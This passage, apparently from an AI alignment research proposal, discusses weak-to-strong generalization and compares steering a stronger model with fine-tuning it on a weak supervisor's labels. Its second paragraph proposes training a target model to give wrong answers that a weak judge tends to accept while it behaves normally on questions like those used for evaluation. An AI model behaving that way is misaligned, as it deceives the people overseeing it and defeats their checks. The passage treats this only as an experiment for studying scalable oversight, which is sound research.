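Fine-tuning on weak labels would be a useful comparison because it has its own problems. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) finds that strong models can overfit to a weak supervisor's mistakes, and that removing the wrong labels can leave a poorer set of questions. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) find in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that the strong model often does worse than its supervisors when the test data differ from the training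 data. Their remedy learns how much weight to give each of several weak models. The experiment should therefore include unfamiliar subjects, where steering might do better than training because it leaves the target's weights unchanged, or worse because the guide is unreliable there.

A further version could test what happens when a target doesn't cooperate, by training one target to give wrong answers that the weak judge tends to accept while behaving normally on questions like those used to choose the guide. Another could use human judges and show the target's answer to only half of them before they label the training examples. If confirmation bias is an important part of the problem, the guide trained on labels from the judges who didn't see the answer should do better.

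In every version, the researchers would have to choose the guide, its strength and the number of drafts using only the weak judge's labels. Choosing them with the correct answers would give the weak supervisor information that nobody overseeing a superhuman system would have.
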